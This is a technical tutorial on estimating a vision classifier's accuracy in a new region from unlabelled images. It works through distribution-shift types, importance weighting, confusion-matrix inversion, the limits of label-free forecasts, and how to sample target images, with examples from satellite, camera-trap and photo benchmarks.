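# Forecasting a Vision Classifier's Accuracy in a New Region from Unlabelled Images

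## What it means to forecast a classifier's accuracy in a new region

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "airport" or "crop field" for a satellite image, or "impala" or "spotted hyena" for a picture from a wildlife camera. Its accuracy is the share of pictures that it labels correctly. Developers usually measure accuracy on labelled pictures that they kept out of training but that come from the same places as the training data. The classifier usually makes more mistakes when users run it in a country, biome (a large area with a characteristic climate and vegetation, such as tundra or savanna) or camera site that its training data did not include.

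Measuring a classifier's accuracy in a new region is hard because someone has to label a decent sample of images from there, which can mean visiting fields or paying a biologist to go through night-time shots of antelope. Unlabelled images are often plentiful. Forecasting a classifier's accuracy means estimating it from those images before anyone labels them. The source region is the place or places whose labelled images trained the classifier, and the target region is the new place.

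### From pixels to confidence

Most current classifiers work in two stages. An encoder, which is a large neural network, takes the pixel values and computes an embedding: a list of numbers of fixed length (2,048 for ResNet50, a common encoder). Pictures with similar content usually get embeddings that lie close together. A much smaller part, the linear head, then turns the embedding $z$ into one score per class by multiplying it with a list of weights for that class, $s_k = w_k \cdot z$. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

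$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the scores for zebra, impala and giraffe are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier predicts zebra, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.66.

Most teams start with an encoder already trained on a very large general collection, such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. They then fine-tune the encoder, which means they continue training it on their own labelled images.

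A confidence of 0.66 means a 66% chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Calibration can fail in a new region. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly released crop-mapping model at 37 sites in 12 countries. Where the dates of the satellite images did not match the local growing season, accuracy fell sharply but confidence stayed high. Between 12% and 51% of each affected scene had confident labels that were almost all wrong. A forecast can still use confidence as an input, but should not treat it as the probability of being right.

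### How far accuracy falls

The standard test for land use is FMoW-WILDS, a set of colour satellite images from over 200 countries with 62 labels for types of building and land use. According to *WILDS* (2020), the paper behind the dataset, it has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, and a model's score is its accuracy in its worst region on images from later years. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder on FMoW-WILDS and got 67.1% accuracy overall but 47.6% in the worst region. Every region supplied at least some of the training images, so accuracy could well be lower in a region that supplied none.

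In the crop study, the model was trained on about 5,000 samples from the United States and averaged 65% accuracy at American sites and 40% at European ones. Better training methods have not closed gaps of this kind. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) built a dataset called DSGR to measure accuracy across world regions, because images from places like Africa and Oceania are scarce. On this dataset, recent techniques designed to make models generalise performed about equally, and weakly, and ordinary training on top of CLIP matched or beat them. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compared eight encoders built for Earth observation on 11 tasks. Scores were around 20% worse outside the training conditions, whatever the encoder's size or design. That figure combines changes of place with changes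 of season, scale and sensor, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of geography.

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. iWildCam is a large collection of such pictures covering 182 species, and its test cameras are at locations absent from the training set. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, report that a fine-tuned CLIP model had an accuracy of 69.6% on iWildCam pictures from familiar cameras and 64.1% on pictures from new ones. Macro-F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and counts every species equally, fell by about a third, from 32.8 to 22.3. Accuracy fell less because the model held up better on common species, which make up more of the pictures.

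A classifier can lose accuracy in a new region partly because it has learned the background. Terra Incognita, a dataset of camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, reserves some cameras for testing. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) recounts their finding that test pictures from the training cameras greatly overstate accuracy at new sites, because a fixed camera photographs the same scene repeatedly and a network can rely on the scene instead of the animal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* also cites a study of 47,279 Parks Canada pictures in which the best model got 95.6% right at the locations it had trained on but only 68.7% at new ones. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), the developers of a detector for British mammals concede that their strong test results do not show that it will work at a new partner's site, and they call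 a labelled cross-site test the most important work still to do.

With everyday photographs, the problem starts with where people take and share them. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) notes that existing image datasets over-represent Western, English-speaking countries. Geo-YFCC contains more than 1.1 million photographs from the sharing site Flickr, covering 1,261 labels and 62 countries, with a known country of origin for each photograph. For GeoDE, contributors in six world regions instead supplied 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of common object, in roughly equal numbers per region.

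Recent figures for photographs show smaller losses than the satellite figures, but the tests were easier. In Crasto and Rolf's tests, a model that identifies species in people's nature photographs scored 58.8% overall and 53.1% in its worst biome. Another model, for Flickr photographs taken within the United States, scored 50.7% overall and 48.1% in the weaker of two groups, urban and rural. These comparisons understate the gap between the worst group and the rest, because the overall average includes the worst group. The shift between urban and rural areas of the United States is also small by the standards of this field.

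### Three ways in which a place can differ

Researchers sort the causes into three kinds by what changes between the source and target regions. Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label.

In covariate shift, the mix of images changes between regions, but a given image keeps the same chance of each label. In symbols, $P(x)$ differs between the regions and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) notes that houses in the United States and Egypt look different from above because architecture, town planning and environment differ. Both are still labelled as houses, but a classifier trained on the United States has seen few houses like those in Egypt. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al Emadi, 2025) lists landscape, climate zone, building style and wealth among the causes of this kind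 of change in satellite images.

Label shift means that the proportions of the classes change while each class looks the same: $P(y)$ differs and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. For example, a classifier might get 95% of zebras right and 60% of duikers, small antelopes that are easy to confuse. At a savanna site where 80% of the animals are zebras and the rest are duikers, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. At a woodland site with the proportions reversed, its accuracy is 67%, a drop of 21 points caused entirely by the change in proportions.

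Concept shift is a change in the relation between how an image looks and its correct label, so that $P(y \mid x)$ itself differs. In the crop study, for example, the model receives three images of a field from three dates, but not the dates or the location. Crops turn green and ripen at times that depend on the local calendar, so the same sequence of green and bare can be winter wheat in one region and something else in another. Kolluru and colleagues held the location fixed and changed only the dates, and accuracy collapsed. They describe the problem as one of timing, but for a classifier that never gets the dates, it means that the same images can have a different correct label. Labelling customs can have the same effect. There are more than sixty regional crop maps with largely incompatible legends, so one map may label a meadow as pasture and a neighbouring map may label it as natural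 vegetation. The images need not change at all in such a case, so no method that uses only unlabelled images can be relied on to detect it.

Moving a classifier to a new region usually brings a mixture of shifts. *GeoNet*, a 2023 benchmark of photographs from different parts of the world, divides the differences between regions into the scene around an object, the design of the object and the proportions of the labels. Differences in scene and design would mostly count as covariate shift, and differences in label proportions as label shift.

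### Two meanings of "drop"

Papers use the word "drop" for two quantities that can give opposite results. One is a model's accuracy on held-out source images minus the same model's accuracy in the target region. Below, "accuracy drop" means this difference in percentage points, unless a study defines it differently. *EarthScape* (2025), a benchmark for geological mapping, calculates the drop this way and reports losses of 22.9% and 20.0% for two networks using raw elevation data.

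The other quantity compares the model with a local rival. Zhang and colleagues train a second model in the target region, test both models there, and compute

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy of source model} - \text{accuracy of local model}}{\text{accuracy of local model}} \times 100\%$$

The result is usually negative, and values near zero mean that the imported model is nearly as good as a home-grown one.

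An older experiment happens to supply the numbers for both. In *IMACS* (2022), a land-use classifier that had learned from European cities scored 93.3% on its own test images and 38.7% on American ones, where a classifier with American training scored 95.1%. The drop against home is 54.6 points, and Δ is −59%. (The two datasets have different class lists and probably different sensors, so geography does not explain all of it.) The two measures agree here because both models were about equally good on their own ground. They need not agree, as these invented figures show:

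| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at home | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the region | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy of a local model there | 62% | 90% |
| Drop against home | 20 points | 10 points |
| Δ against the local model | −3.2% | −22.2% |

Region A is hard for any model, perhaps because of fog or very similar species, so training a local model on labels collected there would gain only two points. Region B has a smaller drop from home accuracy, but local labels would help more there. The drop from home accuracy therefore helps a user decide whether to trust the classifier's output, while Δ helps a user decide whether to spend money on training a local model.

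Another weakness of Δ is that it depends on how well the local model was trained. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared BioCLIP 2, a general species-recognition model, at 20 camera sites with versions updated on earlier pictures from the same site. The unmodified model averaged 75.8%. The updated versions reached 82.2% with a careful training recipe but only 53.2% with a naive one. Depending on the recipe, the general model was either about 6 points behind the local ones or more than 22 points ahead.

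The drop in accuracy from the home region is only meaningful if both regions are scored the same way. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.991 for an African species classifier on held-out crops from its own dataset, and an accuracy of 0.901 for the full system on images from elsewhere. Subtracting one from the other would not give the drop, because the measures differ and only the second figure includes the step of finding the animal.

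### Which region, which model, what percentage

"Can we predict how the model will do?" covers three separate questions, and a method that answers one can be useless for the others.

Someone with one model and many candidate places wants to know where it will do badly. BioCLIP 2 shows why this matters: over 546 camera sites its accuracy was above 90% at 161 and between 50% and 80% at another 162. A team with few annotators needs the sites in the right order, worst first, and does not much care about the exact percentages. The fitting measure is a rank correlation between the forecast and the truth across regions. Spearman's version, with $d_i$ for the difference between a region's two ranks and $n$ regions without ties, is

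$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 when the forecast order is perfect, −1 when it is exactly backwards, and around 0 when the forecast is no better than a random order. Zhang and colleagues use it to evaluate their distances between countries.

A user choosing among several models for one region needs to know which will do best there. Results from the source region can mislead. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) compared image encoders for predicting commuting flows, a different task from classification, and found that their order reversed when the test moved to the United Kingdom. Fergus tested four models on 31,131 camera-trap pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. SpeciesNet, a global classifier trained on more than 65 million images, got 53.0% of species right. The best model, trained on 52,292 images from sub-Saharan Africa, got 90.1%. Two others,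 trained on the same regional data but designed to detect and classify the animal in one step, got 55.6% and 54.7%. Neither the amount of training data nor its region would have given the right order. Rank correlation suits this question too, but it is calculated across models within one region. A high value across regions is no evidence of a high value across models. A distance between two regions that comes from one fixed encoder is the same for every classifier, so it cannot rank them.

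The hardest request is for the percentage itself, and a user needs it to decide whether a map or an animal count is good enough to publish. Here the measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between predicted and true accuracy. Four invented regions show how far it can part company with rank correlation:

| | True accuracy | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
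| Region A | 72% | 92% | 67% |
| Region B | 70% | 90% | 68% |
| Region C | 68% | 88% | 69% |
| Region D | 66% | 86% | 70% |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 points | 3 points |

Annotators could use Forecast 1 to choose the right place to label, but it would badly mislead anyone who used the model's output. Forecast 2 ranks the regions in reverse order, but it is close enough on every region that a user would know the model is right about two times in three.

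A percentage also depends on what counts as correct. SpeciesNet's accuracy is 53.0% when every vague answer, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, counts as a mistake, but almost a third of its answers were vague but true. When it named a species, it was right 93.6% of the time. Kolluru and colleagues merged the crop model's 13 classes into 10 without retraining, and accuracy rose at all 37 sites, by 8.4 points on average. Anyone forecasting a percentage has to choose the list of labels and the scoring rule first.

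## What unlabelled images can and cannot reveal about accuracy

A forecaster has labelled images from the source region and unlabelled images from the target region. These do not determine the classifier's accuracy in the target region, however many images are collected. The forecaster also has to assume something about how the two regions differ, and the choice of assumption can change the forecast by ten points or more.

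### Identical images, different accuracies

Suppose a classifier sorts satellite images into "crop" and "other", and that images come in only two types. Type A is green with straight edges, and type B is everything else. The classifier calls every type A image "crop" and every type B image "other". In the source region half the images show crops, and 90% of the crop images and 30% of the others are type A. Out of 1,000 source images, the classifier gets 450 + 350 = 800 right, an accuracy of 80%:

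| Source region | Crop | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, classified "crop" | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Type B, classified "other" | 50 | 350 | 400 |

In the target region 36% of the images are type A, and nobody has labelled any of them.

Under label shift, only the class proportions differ from the source, so the classifier still gets 90% of crops and 70% of other images right. If crops make up a share $q$ of the target images, the classifier labels a share $0.9q + 0.3(1-q)$ as crops. Setting this equal to the observed 0.36 gives $q = 0.1$, so the accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

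Under covariate shift, as in the source, a type A image shows a crop with probability 450/600 = 75%, and a type B image shows something else with probability 350/400 = 87.5%. The accuracy is then 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

| 1,000 target images | Crop, type A | Other, type A | Crop, type B | Other, type B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 90 | 270 | 10 | 630 | 72% |
| Covariate shift | 270 | 90 | 80 | 560 | 83% |

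Both rows contain 360 images of type A and 640 of type B, and without labels a person can count only these totals. A million more images would only measure the 36% share of type A more precisely. If we drop both assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the type A images could show crops, and likewise for type B, so any accuracy from 0% to 100% fits the data.

### Why more data cannot settle it

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on estimating accuracy without target labels. Suppose we know exactly the source's joint distribution of images and labels, $p_S(x,y)$, and the target's distribution of images, $p_T(x)$. We can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if these distributions, plus any assumptions about the shift, leave a single possibility for $p_T(y \mid x)$,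 the probability of each label given the image in the target.

One half of the proof is short. If only one $p_T(y \mid x)$ is possible, the accuracy of a classifier $f$ follows by averaging over the target images:

$$\text{accuracy}_T(f) = \sum_x p_T(x)\, p_T\big(y = f(x) \mid x\big)$$

For the other half, suppose that two different label probabilities, $p$ and $p'$, both fit everything known. With two classes, "crop" and "other", we can build a classifier that predicts "other" wherever $p$ gives "crop" a higher chance than $p'$ does, and "crop" wherever $p$ gives it a lower chance. On every image where $p$ and $p'$ disagree, this classifier is wrong more often under $p$, so its overall error is also higher under $p$. The source data and the target images are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the classifier's accuracy.

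In the crop example, the probability of "crop" for type A is 75% under covariate shift and 25% under label shift. For type B, it is 12.5% under covariate shift and 1.6% under label shift. Because the probability is higher under covariate shift for both types, the proof's classifier always answers "other". Its accuracy is 65% under covariate shift and 90% under label shift.

Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with two classes whose images follow overlapping bell curves. Their appendix states that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, and that covariate shift gives the higher error whenever class 0 becomes rarer. These claims are too strong, because one term in the last line of the algebra has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, either assumption can give the higher error,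 and for some classifiers the errors are equal. In the crop example, crops become rarer and covariate shift gives the lower error. The impossibility result does not depend on that line of algebra.

Garg and colleagues' proof picks a classifier for which two possible labellings of the images give different accuracies. A forecaster cares about one particular classifier, and the two labellings might give it similar accuracies. Methods that rely on regularities in how trained networks behave may therefore still work. Garg and colleagues propose one in the same paper, average thresholded confidence (ATC), but add that it too must fail on some shifts. Theoretical bounds that tie accuracy to the distance between two regions' image distributions also can't be computed from unlabelled images alone, because they include a term for differences in labelling that only target labels can measure.

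Later work has found the same obstacle in neighbouring problems. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that, in the extreme case where source images carry no information about the label, the class proportions can change without any change in the images. The paper adds that a penalty term used when fitting can select one of several solutions but cannot supply the missing information. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related impossibility for classifiers that return a set of labels, where the set must contain the right label at a chosen rate for each class.

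### Importance weighting, for covariate shift

Under covariate shift the forecaster can reuse the labelled source images, counting each one more or less heavily according to how common such images are in the target region:

$$\text{accuracy}_T = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\, \mathbf{1}\{f(x) = y\}\right]$$

The expectation is over source images, and the last factor is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. In the crop example, a type A image has weight 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 and a type B image has weight 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. Correctly classified type A images make up 45% of all source images, and correctly classified type B images make up 35%, so the forecast accuracy is 0.6 × 45% + 1.6 × 35% = 83%.

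Real images do not fall into two types, so the ratio has to be estimated. A common method is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell source images from target images, usually by their embeddings. If the two sets are the same size and the domain classifier gives an image a probability $\pi$ of coming from the target, the ratio is $\pi/(1-\pi)$. For type A, $\pi$ is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.60) = 0.375, so the ratio is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, as before.

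If the shift is actually label shift, the 83% forecast is 11 points too high, and the weights don't show the error because they depend only on the images.

Target images with no counterpart in the source are a separate problem, because $p_S(x)$ is zero for them and there are no matching source images to reweight. Suppose a fifth of the target images are of a new type C, perhaps terraced hillsides, and the rest keep the 36:64 mix of A and B. Importance weighting gives the accuracy on A and B combined, 83%, but no estimate for C. The overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.4%, if the classifier gets every type C image wrong, to 86.4%, if it gets them all right.

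Garg and colleagues measured how far such gaps throw off accuracy estimates. They tested a version of importance weighting that weights images by the classifier's confidence, after calibrating that confidence on source data. On FMoW-WILDS, the satellite land-use benchmark, its estimates were off by 4.3 points on average. They also used BREEDS, a set of tests in which the classes stay the same but the target can contain subtypes absent from training. The average error ranged from 11 to 17 points over four datasets with familiar subtypes, and from 22 to 32 with new ones. Every region in FMoW-WILDS supplied some training images, so if a new region's houses or fields belong to a subtype missing from the source, the error there may be closer to the new-subtype results than the FMoW-WILDS figure suggests.

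### Inverting the confusion matrix, for label shift

A confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to use it to recover the target's class proportions. Under label shift the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates in both regions, so the mix of its predictions in the target region depends only on the mix of true classes there. Let $C$ be the source confusion matrix, with entry $C_{ij}$ for the share of source images that the classifier calls $i$ and that truly belong to $j$. Let $\mu$ be the shares of each prediction among the target images, and $w_j$ the target share of class $j$ divided by its source share. Then

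$$\mu = C w, \qquad w = C^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{accuracy}_T = \sum_j w_j C_{jj}$$

For the crop classifier,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36\\0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.45 & 0.15\\0.05 & 0.35\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{crop}}\\w_{\text{other}}\end{pmatrix}$$

and the solution is $w_{\text{crop}} = 0.2$ and $w_{\text{other}} = 1.8$. Crops therefore fall from 50% to 10% of images, and the accuracy is 0.2 × 45 + 1.8 × 35 = 72%.

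With two classes, the last step doesn't require a matrix. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), a paper on error rates across groups of people, gives the target error as the share of positives times the classifier's miss rate, plus the share of negatives times its false-alarm rate. Here, that is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%.

Lipton and colleagues state three conditions: the label-shift assumption must hold, every class in the target must also occur in the source, and the matrix must be invertible, which roughly means that the classifier must respond differently to each class. If the crop example is actually a case of covariate shift, the method's estimate of 72% is 11 points too low.

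A barely invertible confusion matrix can turn small measurement errors into large forecast errors, even when label shift holds exactly. In the crop example, a one-point error in the measured share of "crop" predictions changes the accuracy forecast by a third of a point. With a poor classifier that calls 90% of crop images "crop" but also 80% of the others, the same error moves the estimated crop share by ten points and the accuracy forecast by seven. With 62 land-use classes or 182 animal species, some pairs are bound to be this hard to tell apart, and the classifier may never predict some rare classes. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead of the single top answer, or merging the classes that cause the problem.

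*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) discusses an alternative that estimates the class weights by maximum likelihood, treating the classifier's probabilities as if they were the true ones. This method depends more on good calibration on source data.

The published tests make the matrix method look somewhat better than it is. Lipton and colleagues created label shift by resampling handwritten digits and small photographs, which guaranteed that their main assumption held.

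Classes absent from the source do the most damage, because the classifier gets every such image wrong and the matrix has no column for them. Suppose 20% of the target images show solar farms, which the source never included, and all of them are type B. Crops make up another 20% and other land 60%, and both look the same as in the source. Type A images then make up 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 36% of the target, as before. The matrix method still forecasts 72%, but the true accuracy is 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 + 0 = 60%.

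*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) confirms that when the target data contain a new class, neither its share nor its appearance can be identified without further assumptions. A popular remedy is to assume that the new class is separable from the old ones in some precise sense, but according to the paper, such conditions are hard to enforce in practice and even normal distributions violate them.

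New classes are common when a classifier moves between continents. *GeoNet*, a benchmark of photographs from the United States and Asia, notes that many of the 5,000 concepts it started from, such as Bengal tigers and bald eagles, belong to one part of the world. One of its tests used the 200 ImageNet classes with the most pictures in each region, and only 62 classes appeared on both lists.

### Which assumption geography respects

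*GeoNet* splits an image into foreground objects $f$ and background $b$, and assumes that the two are independent once the class is known. The joint distribution then factors into three parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(b \mid y)\, P(f \mid y)\, P(y)$$

Context shift is a change in the first factor, such as the same kind of market or living room appearing in different surroundings. Design shift is a change in the second, such as castles and candles having different shapes in the two regions. The third factor is the class mix. Label shift requires the first two factors to stay fixed, but both visibly change in the photographs.

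The benchmark also allows a rough estimate of how much the class mix matters. The team built a balanced version with 200 to 300 images per class and compared the accuracy drops of models that had learned from American images and faced Asian ones:

| | Home accuracy | Accuracy in Asia | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, original | 56.4% | 36.3% | 20.1 points |
| Scenes, balanced | 55.5% | 42.6% | 12.9 points |
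| Objects, original | 56.4% | 37.0% | 19.4 points |
| Objects, balanced | 52.7% | 37.3% | 15.4 points |

Balancing class proportions removed about a third of the accuracy drop for scenes and a fifth for objects, so even a perfect correction for those proportions would not account for most of the drop. These fractions are approximate, because balancing also discarded about a quarter of the classes, the ones with few images.

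GeoNet's case against covariate shift is weaker because it takes the term to imply a uniform discrepancy across all images, which is not the usual meaning. New backgrounds and designs are compatible with covariate shift, since a picture of a castle has the same correct label in both regions. In practice, though, the source data may contain few similar pictures. Forecasters also compare embeddings instead of pixels, and an embedding can discard the detail that separates two classes. Two pictures with different correct labels can then have nearly the same embedding, and the probability of each label given that embedding will vary with the local class mix.

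Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to see which kind of shift caused a loss, once some target labels exist. They define a shared mix of images, $M$, made up of those common in both regions. With $R_S(x)$ and $R_T(x)$ for the classifier's error rate on images like $x$ in the source and target, the rise in error splits into three terms:

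$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_S] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_S]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_T - R_S]}_{\text{same images, changed labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[R_T] - \mathbb{E}_M[R_T]}_{\text{unfamiliar images}}$$

They applied this to embeddings on FMoW-WILDS, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. For a network with ordinary training, the two image-mix terms accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, which suggests that importance weighting could help, but this result combines changes over time with changes of place. They also tested a network trained to make source and target embeddings hard to tell apart. The image-mix terms shrank, but the changed-labels term grew and target accuracy was no better. Similar embeddings from a network trained this way are therefore poor evidence of good accuracy.

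In another of their tests, on census records, a model of employment fell from 70% accuracy in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The researchers had left education out of the inputs, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The crop-mapping model was similarly missing an input, the dates of its images.

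For close-up photographs of plants, class proportions matter more than GeoNet would suggest. Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *DivShift*, assembled almost 7.5 million pictures from the nature app iNaturalist, taken along the west coast of North America. They trained models in California or British Columbia and tested them in neighbouring states and provinces. They then compared the change in accuracy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the species mixes, a measure that is 0 for identical proportions and 1 when nothing overlaps. Some of the results for the Californian model, with the divergence multiplied by 100:

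| Target | Divergence of species mix | Change in accuracy per image | Change in average accuracy per species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baja California | 59.7 | −10.3 points | +5.9 points |
| Oregon | 70.3 | −24.6 points | −0.9 points |
| Nevada | 75.6 | −14.2 points | −0.2 points |
| British Columbia | 79.0 | −29.1 points | −15.2 points |
| Baja California Sur | 87.5 | −39.9 points | −10.1 points |

Sierra and colleagues find it encouraging that accuracy always changed by less than the divergence, but the comparison means little because divergence is not measured in percentage points. The ordering is more informative. In their figures, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy drop is 0.86 over the eight places where they tested the Californian model, and 0.90 over the five where they tested the British Columbian one. In Oregon and Nevada, the average species was about as easy to recognise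 as in California, which is roughly what label shift predicts, although the averages cover different sets of species. In British Columbia and Baja California Sur, the model got worse at recognising species.

The team tested each model only on species from its own training set, so these results leave out any accuracy lost to unseen species. Divergence also doesn't show whether accuracy will rise or fall. A model trained on pictures from iNaturalist's most active users scored 4.9 points higher on pictures from casual users, despite a divergence of 33, while a model trained on the casual users' pictures lost 23.1 points on those from active users. Computing the divergence also required labels from the target. Without them, a forecaster would have to estimate the species mix, perhaps with the matrix method.

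Unlabelled images can still determine accuracy under a weaker assumption than label shift. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the same unknown function to change the appearance of every class. It proves that the target's class proportions remain identifiable if the function comes from a limited family, the source classes look sufficiently distinct, and every source class occurs in the target. But a single function would poorly describe a region where castles look different from those in the source and bottled water looks the same.

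The worst case for either estimator is a change in the rule that links embedding and label. In *When Local Gains Fail to Transfer*, Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026) found such a change across four wildfires in Greece and Spain. They trained a linear classifier to predict which 10-metre squares of land would burn, using embeddings from the year before each fire. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen burned square scores higher than a randomly chosen unburned one, so 0.5 is guessing. With TESSERA embeddings, the average AUC was 0.87 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same fire and 0.69 when it was trained on the other three. With the separately developed AlphaEarth embeddings, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

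A linear classifier is a list of weights, so two classifiers can be compared by the cosine of the angle between their lists, where 1 means the same rule and 0 means the rules have nothing in common. Stark and colleagues compared each fire's rule with the rule from the other three. The cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 with TESSERA and from 0.03 to 0.41 with AlphaEarth. In most cases, the part of each rule specific to one fire gave almost the full local AUC by itself. Training on eight labelled blocks from the new fire, each 5 km across, was enough for TESSERA to beat simple vegetation indices again. Adding 59,000 labelled squares from the other fires to those blocks made the TESSERA classifier worse.

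Classifiers that used only the two to sixteen main directions of variation in the TESSERA embeddings did better on an unseen fire than classifiers that used all 128 dimensions.

Burning is an unusually hard label to predict because it depends on wind and ignition as well as on what a satellite can record, and four fires is a small sample. Stark and colleagues also note that the unburned land differed from fire to fire, which may explain some of the loss. Still, the embeddings came from general-purpose models, and no one could have detected from the unlabelled target embeddings that the rule had changed.

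### Signs to look for

The easiest way to get some evidence about the kind of shift before labelling any images is to ask a local expert whether the image alone is enough to determine the label. If the expert also needs the date, the location or the local mapping rules, concept shift is a real possibility and there is little reason to trust a forecast made without labels.

Outside statistics can help distinguish between assumptions when the images alone cannot. In the crop example, label shift implies that 10% of target images show crops, covariate shift implies 35%, and the solar-farm scenario implies 20%. An agricultural census would greatly help to choose between them, if the images are a fair sample of the land. Species lists and land registers also show whether the target contains classes that the source lacks.

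Computing both forecasts is useful because a large gap between them gives a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Close agreement is only weak reassurance, since both forecasts can be wrong, as 72% and 83% are when the true accuracy is 60%.

Negative estimates of class shares are another warning that label shift may not hold. If only 24% of the target images were type A, the label-shift equation would put the share of crops at −10%, so label shift could not be the whole explanation. Small negative values for rare classes can also come from sampling noise. Lipton and colleagues describe a finer test, which weights the source images by the estimated class ratios and checks whether their average features match those of the target images to within sampling error. A clear mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a match is weaker evidence for it. With only two image types and two classes,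 the test cannot detect a violation when the type A share is between 30% and 90%, because some crop share between 0 and 100% reproduces any type A share in that range.

The main check for importance weighting is whether the source and target images overlap. If a domain classifier confidently identifies many images as coming from the target region, those images have few counterparts in the source. A second check is the effective number of source images, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is about 806 out of 1,000 in the crop example. If it falls to 30, the forecast rests on about 30 images, however many the source region supplied. If a fifth of the target images have no counterpart in the source, the forecast for the crop classifier should be a range from 66% to 86%, and even that range holds only under covariate shift.

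## Sampling the new region and reducing its image embeddings

The overlap check and every other label-free method depend on which images represent the two regions. A badly drawn sample can create a false difference between the regions or hide a real one, and no formula applied later can correct the error.

### Drawing the images

The target sample should match the images the classifier will receive in use. If a ministry plans to map crops across a province all year round, the sample needs images from the whole province, every season and the satellites that will supply the map. Zhang and colleagues list terrain, season, acquisition conditions, instruments and collection protocols among the causes of regional shift. A sample from one dry month and one satellite leaves most of these out. Matching the target months to the source months gives the wrong answer if the classifier will run in other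 months, since a change of dates alone was enough to ruin the crop-mapping model.

The simplest way to get a representative sample is to list the combinations of place, season and sensor in the planned use, estimate the share of images each will supply, and draw images at random within each combination in those proportions. Choosing images by convenience tends to overrepresent cloud-free scenes, which are easier to download, and cameras near roads, which are easier to visit.

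The sample should also go through the same processing as the images in use. If a detector first crops the animal out of each camera-trap picture, the comparison should use crops, not whole frames. Even the resizing method matters. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, cite work in which resizing identical images in different ways changed a widely used embedding distance by several points.

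The number of images is a poor guide to how much a sample reveals if many come from one camera. Suppose that 30% of the variance of an embedding coordinate comes from differences between cameras and 70% from differences between pictures at the same camera. With $S$ cameras and $n$ pictures in total, spread evenly, the variance of the sample average, as a share of the coordinate's own variance, is

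$$\frac{0.3}{S} + \frac{0.7}{n}$$

The variance is 0.0614 for 500 pictures from five cameras, about the same as for 16 unrelated pictures, and 0.0044 for 500 pictures from 100 cameras, about the same as for 227 unrelated pictures. More pictures from the same five cameras could never bring it below 0.06. Visiting many sites, capping the number of frames from each, and taking one frame from each burst is therefore better. The same applies to neighbouring satellite tiles.

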